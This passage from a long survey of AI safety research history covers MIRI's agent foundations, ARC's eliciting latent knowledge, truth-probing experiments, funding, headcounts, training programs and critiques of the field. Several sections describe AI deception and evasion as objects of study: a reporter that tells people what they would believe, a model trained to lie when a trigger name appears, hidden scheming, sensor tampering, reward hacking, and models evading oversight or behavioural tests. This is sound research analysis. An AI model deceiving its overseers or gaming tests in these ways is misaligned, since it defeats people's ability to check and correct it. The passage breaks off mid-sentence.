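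*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. As trading continues, a slow process proves one theorem after another. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

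Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for all large *n*. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out $1 on about one in ten. The profit would average 5 cents a share, or $50 for every thousand digits, and the total would keep growing. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument. If an efficient program can detect a pattern in mathematics, a trader can use that program to profit from any market whose prices don't reflect the pattern, so a logical inductor must learn it.

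Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition and that many other properties follow from it, such as accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs. Earlier researchers could list properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, but they had no agreed standard for a solution, and one of the leading proposals was impossible for any computer even to approximate. On this narrow question, logical induction was much like an exemplar in Kuhn's sense.

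But the theorem did not provide a usable method. The algorithm wastes computing power, and it doesn't decide what to think about or what to do. Its guarantees hold only eventually, with weak bounds on how long that may take, so the price in the π example could be badly wrong for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares did not mind that machine learning researchers had no use for it. He valued it because people could now write down at least one sensible way of assigning such probabilities.

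### Embedded agency

In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI reorganized the agenda in "Embedded Agency", an illustrated introduction. In most theories of rational choice, an agent stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, which causes four kinds of difficulty.

1. It can't step outside the world to compare what would happen under each choice.
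2. It is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it.
3. It can change itself or build successors, and must decide whether to trust them.
4. It consists of parts, which may work against one another.

An agent that knows its own program can have trouble comparing its choices. In one puzzle, such an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if the agent is going to take the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. A badly designed agent can prove this sentence, conclude that the $5 is better, and take it.

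"Embedded Agency" was good scoping work. It showed how MIRI's scattered puzzles arose from a single source, but it was less helpful to someone who wanted to start working on them. Unlike "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", it offered no first experiments, so a reader had to invent new mathematics and then judge whether that mathematics clarified anything. Soares wrote the same year that until recently MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by hiring a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician.

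### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good this research was. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Eight outside academics and four technical advisors, including Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, reviewed the papers. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors mostly thought that solving the problems MIRI worked on would not be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million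 a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for giving anything included doubt about its own verdict and credit for MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem.

The outside academics who reviewed MIRI's work did not see its strongest result, logical induction. It was one of the five, but MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. The prediction may have been fair, but it implied that a skilled outsider couldn't tell good work in agent foundations from bad.

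Open Philanthropy increased its support the next year, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favorably. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, and Good Ventures lists a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and projected a budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020, by which time it had about 20 researchers.

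### Secrecy, failure and the turn to policy

Much of that growth went into research directions that MIRI had started in 2017. Its engineers wrote software to test ideas about AI. They also looked for a way to produce AI systems that people could understand, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. In 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it decided to release them.

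One reason he gave was that a real insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would. Another was that researchers who worried about this had been avoiding ideas, and they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to share nothing. He also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to others, much as physicists learned more from Maxwell's equations than from Faraday's notebooks. He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get criticism and raise money, and people elsewhere who studied the same problems could not collaborate on the new work.

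Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that this work had made less concrete progress than expected and was being cut back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* quotes Soares as saying that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep focusing on them. Because MIRI had not published the technical details, outsiders could learn little from the failure. Agent foundations research continued, mostly in public. Garrabrant published a new mathematical account of agents that year, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a theory of learning for agents too small to model their whole world.

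In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward machines smarter than people. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year.

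### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC published its first report, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK), in December 2021. In it, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system called SmartVault that guards a diamond.

1. A network called the predictor receives video of the vault and a plan of action, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards.
2. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.
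3. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they know the answer.

A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the photograph. People want the reporter to reveal the theft, but two very different reporters fit the training data equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor represents, whereas a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe.

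| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief took it and put up a photograph | No | Yes |

People can label only the cases they understand, so training never separates the two. More examples of the same kind don't help.

The report developed its ideas as a contest between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the method produces a human simulator. The builder might penalize complicated reporters, hoping that the direct translator is simpler. The breaker replies that the predictor may represent the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated than simulating a person. The builder might also have people use AI assistants to label harder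 cases, but the reporter can then learn to simulate people with assistants, and a cleverer theft will fool those people too. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Some entries contained ideas that ARC had not considered, but none solved the problem. Outsiders could evidently take up ELK quickly, which they had rarely done with MIRI's problems. But each entry was assessed by arguing about an imaginary vault, with ARC's own staff as judges. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts finding that ELK made sense philosophically but having trouble translating it into experiments on current models.

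### Tests on real models

Some researchers did find experiments. In late 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues, then at Berkeley, looked for a sign of truth inside language models without telling the method which statements were true. They gave a model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and trained a small probe on its activations to assign the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimized

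$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one answer is right. The second penalizes a probe that assigns 50% to both. Across six models, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

The next year, a team at Google DeepMind showed that many things besides truth satisfy this formula. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probe often learned Alice's opinion instead. This is close to ELK's original difficulty, because what a person would believe is just as consistent as what is true.

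Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, had more success in 2023 with models they had trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could still recover most of the correct answers on prompts that included it. So models can retain the truth in a form that is easy to read even when they state something else. But the researchers could check the answers themselves, and ELK was about cases where nobody could.

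### From heuristic arguments to competing with sampling

ARC meanwhile went further into theory with an approach it called mechanistic anomaly detection. If people understood why the predictor normally shows a diamond, they might notice when it shows one for a different reason, such as a photograph. This required a formal notion of an explanation. Proofs were impractical for large networks, so in 2022 ARC began to develop "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

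Mathematicians estimate how common twin primes are in this way. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about one *n* in 191. But *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even, which raises the estimate to about one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about one in 127. No step is a proof, but with further corrections the estimate comes close to the true count.

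In 2025 ARC adopted a goal that was easier to measure. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as predicting a network's average output from its weights more accurately than someone could by running it on random inputs. This matters for safety because tests can easily miss rare behavior. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million runs, 300 test runs will almost certainly show nothing, but an estimate based on its weights might still reveal the danger.

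A single neuron shows the idea. If its input *z* follows a standard bell curve and its output is *z* when positive and zero otherwise, its average output is

$$E[\max(z,0)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399.$$

Running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a network with several layers, ARC's method passes a statistical summary of the activations from each layer to the next. Hilton (2026) reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method, which never runs the network, beats sampling in theory and in practice for simple, wide networks with random weights.

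A network has random weights only before training. Hilton calls the result part of the "base case" and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve it. The contest gives entrants a number to beat, which the ELK contest did not, and ARC promises at least $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

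*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in June 2026, said that ARC had no nontrivial example that it fully understood of how to use the structure a network acquires in training. ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, and the researcher couldn't explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, had raised a related doubt in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation of a model would have to include any hidden scheming, which may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training, but leave out countless other details that also contribute nothing, and he did not see how it could do both. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

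Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the next month that he was also joining OpenAI's board. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's overall chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

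### Newer theoretical groups

Few people work on either program. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work full time on ARC's approach. Dovetail's work is the closest to MIRI's original program. It studies questions such as when a system's behavior implies that it has the internal structure of an agent, and describes many of its problems in terms of deconfusion and finding definitions.

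Two other groups study trained networks. Timaeus, founded in 2023, uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study how networks develop during training. It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the researchers demand a lower error. If the volume of weights within ε of the lowest error is roughly proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

a smaller λ means that many settings of the weights work almost equally well, and so that the network is in a sense simpler. In 2024, researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere used changes in λ to divide the training of a small language model into stages, including the one in which induction heads form. The group applied related methods to the internal structure of small language models in 2025.

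Simplex started from a theory of ideal prediction. An ideal observer of a process with three hidden states tracks the probability of each state, and these probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one artificial process, the theory predicts that the points form a fractal. In 2024, Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer on that process and found the fractal in its activations. This is one of the few results in AI safety that would have satisfied Lakatos, since the theory predicted something surprising that researchers then observed. Simplex published further work on such representations in 2025.

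### Why they stayed small

Secrecy explains little about why these two programs stayed small. MIRI had published its agent foundations work for years before its 2018 secrecy policy, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers were already unimpressed in 2016. ARC published ELK in full and paid people to work on it. Secrecy did more damage to the research directions MIRI started in 2017, which outsiders could not improve or properly criticize.

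A shortage of entry points explains why MIRI's program stayed small better than it explains why ARC's did. Agent foundations required unusual mathematicians, but ELK drew nearly 200 proposals within about two months. The entrants could not check for themselves whether an idea had worked. The InceptionV1 researchers were also few, but anyone could check their claims on the same network. Burns and his critics at Google DeepMind could settle a disagreement within a year because they were arguing about real models. The lack of such tests seems to be the main reason agent foundations and ELK stayed small, although ELK became testable only when researchers replaced it with an easier problem.

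We can't tell from a program's growth whether its original problems were too hard or simply the wrong ones. Agent foundations looks more likely than ELK to have worked on the wrong ones. The AI systems that were later built are neural networks trained on data, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisors thought MIRI's work was least likely to help, and the Löbian obstacle has not mattered for any of them. MIRI's defenders can reply that its theorems were never meant for direct use. Soares wrote in 2018 that systems built like those of the time would be too opaque to align, and MIRI gave up on solving alignment in time without deciding that the problem was unimportant. This position is consistent, but it leaves little that could count as evidence against the research.

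ELK has become more relevant as models have improved. Auditors at Anthropic now read descriptions of what a model seems to suspect or intend, and have no direct way to check them. Christiano defends theoretical work out of a similar worry that a model that merely tries to avoid getting caught will look good in every behavioral test. Training against the failures that people notice, he argues, may only make it more careful. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI broadly surpasses people at 20% to 30%. John Wentworth and others go further and argue that most empirical work avoids the hard part of the problem.

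If Christiano is right, a few dozen theorists would be a reasonable investment even if they would probably fail. His case is also easier to test than MIRI's was. He thinks if ARC's approach doesn't work, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

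## Who paid for the work and who trained the researchers

MIRI's budget roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2020, but few people took up its research problems. Interpretability became a large field with hardly any recorded grants. The size of a budget therefore explains little by itself. It also matters who paid and whether the money came before or after the research.

### From one donor to several

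Most of the early money came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025). Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021, according to a database of the field's history published with a 2026 LessWrong post. Most of the $43.2 million it spent in 2017 was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, so that total does not show a sudden expansion of research. The next largest donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $144 million from 2020 to 2025, mostly to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

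A third donor briefly seemed likely to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed the FTX Future Fund, which began making grants in February 2022. By August it had made $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety, or about $32 million by a broader estimate. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned.

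Grantees lost money that the fund had promised but not yet paid. Those already paid couldn't be sure of keeping their grants, because FTX's customers and creditors had a claim on the money. Some grantees had to give it back. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return its $1.25 million. Redwood Research, a technical lab in Berkeley, had received $6.6 million from the fund in July, but it also had $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $5.3 million the next. Grantees without a second funder were probably in much more trouble.

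The database compares the $18.7 million with about $160 million that the fund had promised. This comparison overstates AI safety's loss because the $160 million also covered pandemic prevention and the fund's other causes.

Philanthropic funding has since grown far beyond its level before the collapse. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. As recently as March 2026, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Coefficient Giving now says its main constraint is staff time.

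The field has become only slightly less dependent on one funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Most of the change comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

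More of the field's money may soon come from the companies it studies. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Still, if much of this wealth goes to AI safety, funding for people who test the companies' models will depend partly on the companies' success.

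### What the grant totals leave out

The LessWrong database lists 79 grants worth about $764 million. It keeps venture capital separate, because investors expect a return.

| Source of money | Total in the database | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415 million | Individual grants and some funds' yearly totals |
| Governments | $339 million | Mostly announced budgets, some spread over four or five years |
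| AI companies' joint safety fund | $9 million | Two rounds of grants |
| Venture capital (not in the $764 million) | $268 million | Investments in five start-ups |
| Company payrolls | None | – |

The post concludes that governments overtook philanthropy in about 2023. That may be true of 2023, when Britain announced £100 million at once, but the funders' own figures contradict it for later years. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 exceed the government total the database lists for any year. The database lists about $28 million for Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2024, whereas Coefficient Giving reports $46 million. The database also lists only $9 million in total for Longview, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025. The government total is incomplete too, because it leaves out the running budget of Britain's institute,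 about £50 million a year.

Company payrolls are the most serious omission. The database has only $1.04 million in interpretability grants, while its count of interpretability papers rises from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. By the post's calculation, the field produced 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants. Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic paid the salaries of the people who did much of the work, and salaries aren't recorded as grants.

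A headcount gives some idea of the missing amount. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) sorts organizations by their main subject and lists 122 people under interpretability. Of these, 40 worked at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire, a start-up that raised $50 million to develop interpretability tools. If only half of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability and each cost $300,000 a year, the company would have spent $6 million a year on them, about six times all the interpretability grants in the database.

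The venture capital figure, by contrast, overstates the funding. About two-thirds of it went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which protect businesses' AI systems from attackers. That work is useful, but few people who worried about AI safety in 2014 had it in mind.

### Whether money came before the research

Philanthropists funded AI governance work early. The database's governance series rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023. But the figures quoted for it omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million, more than all the quoted years combined. Much of the money therefore came before governments wanted advice, as it had in bioethics.

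ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, but the database lists no grants for evaluations until 2024. The listed grants since then total about $97 million, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Government programs in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union account for $76 million of this, or 79%.

The sudden start is partly due to how the database categorizes funding. It lists Britain's £100 million under field-building, although the institute that money paid for mainly runs evaluations, and it may have listed ARC Evals' funding under general technical safety. Still, governments probably did begin to pay on a large scale after a few small teams had shown what an evaluation looked like.

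Government money also has limits. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy can help build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators can later hire the people it has trained.

Open Philanthropy and the FTX fund gave Redwood $26.7 million in 2021 and 2022, well before it had a research program. By 2023 it had worked out an agenda for AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to get around its developers' safeguards. Other groups later took up that agenda. Philanthropists also funded MIRI for years before its 2017 research directions failed, so early money gives researchers time to find a program but can't guarantee that they will.

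The database has no grants specifically for RLHF. The number of papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because companies needed it for their products. Philanthropy may have helped at the beginning. OpenAI received Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017, the year OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published the backflip experiment. The grant was for general support, though, and nobody can tell how much of it went to that work.

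Researchers funded by a company can work directly on its models, but the funding can stop when the company's priorities change, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The paper counts in these comparisons come from keyword searches, which favor fields with settled names. The term "agent foundations" barely appears before 2024, even though MIRI had been publishing for years, which may be why the field seems to have received far more money than its papers justify. The searches also became broader as the project went on, which accounts for part of the apparent growth in some subjects.

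### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on governance and other subjects. For 2025, he estimated 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

He got these numbers by using Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. The UK AI Security Institute had the most technical staff in his table, with 50. METR had 31 and Google DeepMind 30. The agent foundations groups he counts as still active total only eight people, compared with 100 for evaluations.

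McAleese estimates that technical staff grew 21% a year, but he assumed that each organization had always had as many people as it has now. An institute with ten staff in 2025 also counts as ten in 2015, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

Commenters on McAleese's post mostly thought the total was too low. He had counted people at self-described AI safety organizations, which leaves out academics who work on the same problems under other names. One commenter from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the table, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The table also overcounts in places. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on questions relevant to advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he was estimating employment at safety organizations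 as a proxy for the size of the field.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. The closest figure comes from Dewi Erwan, who runs the training organization BlueDot Impact. He said in an October interview published by the organization that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. His category is probably wider than McAleese's, so the difference between the two figures can't be read as a year's growth.

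### Courses, ARENA and MATS

Many of these people first learned about the subject at university. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. A quarter named a university group among their four main influences. Respondents knew the survey came from Open Philanthropy, which funds such groups, and this may have raised the figure.

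Introductory courses extended this kind of reading group to many more people. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says the organization began with reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, and has now trained more than 10,000 people. The courses are free and online, and take 25 to 40 hours.

BlueDot Impact also says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If that were true of all 10,000, 2,500 people would have found such roles, about as many as Erwan thinks work in the whole field. Either the rate applies only to some graduates or "impactful" includes a lot of work other than full-time AI safety. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, which accounts for part of the difference.

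ARENA, a five-week program in London, teaches people who can already program to do technical research. Participants mostly work in pairs. The first week, which is optional, covers neural networks and includes building GPT-2 from scratch. In the second week, participants reproduce results from interpretability papers on topics such as induction heads, superposition and sparse autoencoders. The third week covers reinforcement learning, including RLHF, and the fourth covers designing and running evaluations. In the last week, participants do a project of their own.

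For the course that ended in June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and 26 people finished. They rated their skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards, and guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken nearly ten weeks. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end, but they had all received their offers before the course began. ARENA can take more credit for two others, who were in hiring processes that arose from their stay in London.

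MATS, a mentoring program, comes closest to an apprenticeship. Students connected with a Stanford group started it as a side project. Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 about 2,200 people were applying for 120 places in one cohort. Each fellow works for 12 weeks with a mentor, usually someone at an AI company, a government institute or a research nonprofit. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing, a research manager and $12,000 for computing.

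MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers and over 160 papers since late 2021. It reports that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10% have helped found an organization or research team, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. GovAI runs a similar fellowship for policy, and reports that in 2025 people from its programs went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and other places.

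The 80% figure is hard to verify. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were working on alignment or control, but only 46% of alumni had replied. If nobody else had stayed in the field, the true share would have been 36%. The 78% also includes the 29% of respondents who were doing independent research without a job at a safety organization. MATS (2026) treats the results of the program's 2025 survey as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

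### Whether short programs choose the field's topics

Short training programs need projects that participants can finish in a few weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists projects such as testing activation probes on Indonesian text, extending an existing sycophancy benchmark and reproducing a study of how models try to persuade people. ARENA's curriculum has a week each on interpretability and evaluations, where a beginner can rerun a known result and immediately see whether it worked. It has no week on agent foundations, for which exercises are hard to imagine.

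The selection of fellows may push in the same direction. For its empirical projects, MATS scored applicants in summer 2026 with the formula

$$\text{score}=0.50\,mR+0.35\,T+0.15\,S,$$

where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical skills and *S* for soft skills. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.6 if it is distant. Someone who scores 8 on everything but comes from a distant subject gets 6.4, less than an applicant with a direct match who scores 6.5 on everything. Mentors then choose among those who get through. This is a reasonable way to find people who will finish a 12-week project, but it makes it harder for someone from another subject to bring in an unfamiliar idea.

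Several facts count against a strong version of this worry. MATS also has tracks for theory and policy, and it found that some alumni had joined MIRI's agent foundations team or started groups with theories of their own. A short project can also grow into a long one. One founder of Timaeus thought MATS had brought the group's agenda forward by more than a year, though something like it would have appeared anyway. Many alumni were interested in interpretability, but they may have been interested before they applied. The surveys can't separate the program's influence from applicants' existing interests, because they don't compare fellows with similar applicants who were rejected.

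The programs have probably had a clearer effect on which jobs people prepare for. The forum writer guneyulasturker, who was planning an organization to build the neighboring field of AI welfare, cited a common criticism that AI safety's training had become "over-optimized for researchers". The field also needs people to run organizations and choose grants, and Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff suggests that grantmakers are scarce.

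Some of the newest grants fund work that takes longer than a summer. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

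## Whether growth meant progress

Training programs need projects that a newcomer can finish in a summer. Some critics think whole fields similarly grew because researchers and funders stayed with problems that gave quick results, whether or not solving them would help prevent a catastrophe.

John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research, made this case bluntly in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

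### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on problems that are easy to study rather than the ones that matter, and he links to other essays to support this. His own argument is about how this happened and what to do about it.

1. Easy problems keep people. One newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Another spends the same months on debate and has a small result to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether his result matters for human survival.
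2. Companies choose convenient theories. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will favor the safety researcher whose views seem to allow it.
3. Newcomers avoid the hard part. Someone notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, sees no way to start on this, and goes back to an easier problem. Afterwards she finds a justification, for example that future AI systems will solve the hard part.
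4. Some people can make progress on the hard part. Wentworth thinks physicists often can, because they know a lot of applied mathematics and can borrow tools from other subjects.
5. The field recruits other people. Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, attract fairly typical science undergraduates.

He concludes that the field should recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and that they should form a mostly separate community.

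The first premise is the most convincing, and it fits the histories of ELK and agent foundations well. But Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Debate, his example of an easy problem, also led to a hard one. OpenAI's researchers ran into obfuscated arguments, and most of them then stopped work, as he would predict. But theorists later worked on this obstacle, which they knew about only because people had run the debates.

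The last two premises have less support. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* with figures from the MATS program replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and that about half of the people it accepted were working professionals. Wentworth's evidence about physicists is his impression of the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, and he names no result that came from the conference. Simplex, whose founders include a physicist, would have been a better example, though its best-known result is an experiment on a trained network.

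Another commenter doubted that anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Wentworth's sources list different ones, and Paul Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. If most people are wrong about which problems those are, a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that this had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting.

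Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared Wentworth's complaint to the old criticism that neural networks learned only the surface of language, so making them larger was not progress toward intelligence. Wentworth replied that safety work would have to stay relevant once other parts of the problem were solved, and that most of it would not. He made an exception for interpretability, which he wrote could plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

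That exception covers a lot of research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 35% were about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 18% about alignment training. Almost none dealt with the catastrophic risks that researchers cite when explaining the field's importance to the public. The count overstates how much the field neglects those risks, because it leaves out forum posts and company reports, where much of the work on them appears.

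*Whose Safety?* focuses mainly on harm to Black communities, a very different concern from Wentworth's. It found that 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. These critics would disagree about what the field should study instead, but both think researchers have settled on studying what is convenient.

### Methods for a technology that changes

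Even work on an important problem could be wasted if the technology changes. A 2018 version of this argument compares AI safety to managing horse manure. New York had more than 100,000 horses in the 1890s, and their waste threatened public health. A sensible engineer would have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars then eliminated the problem and created new ones, such as exhaust fumes.

According to the argument, research can lose its value in two ways. The problem may vanish, as horse manure did, or it may remain while its solutions stop working. People still need protection from collisions, but airbags and traffic lights have little in common with whatever once protected them from runaway horses. Safety researchers in 2018 took for granted many things that might change, including gradient-based training, a clear line between training and use, and agents that choose from a fixed list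 of actions.

The move from image models and game-playing agents to language models was an early test of progress, and the problems carried over better than the solutions. Reward hacking, seen earlier in toy boat races, appeared in commercial programming agents, and neurons with several unrelated meanings obstructed work on language models just as they had on InceptionV1. Attainable utility preservation remained hard to use outside small grids. Feature visualization was hard to apply to text because it makes many tiny changes to pixels, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The main exception is learning from human comparisons, which was tested on Atari games and simulated robots and later became standard for chatbots.

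The shift to language models was a mild test of whether earlier research would stay useful, because language models are still neural networks that developers train by gradient descent and then release. A larger change in technology could make more of the research less useful. But researchers can't keep their work useful just by avoiding current technology. MIRI's mathematics didn't depend on any particular kind of AI system, and so far it has been less useful for language models than much of the work on Atari games and image networks.

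### Safetywashing

Researchers who work on measurable problems can at least point to rising scores, but a safety score can rise just because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

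1. They put the results in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the set of weights *v* that spreads the models out most. The capabilities score of model *i* is its weighted total:

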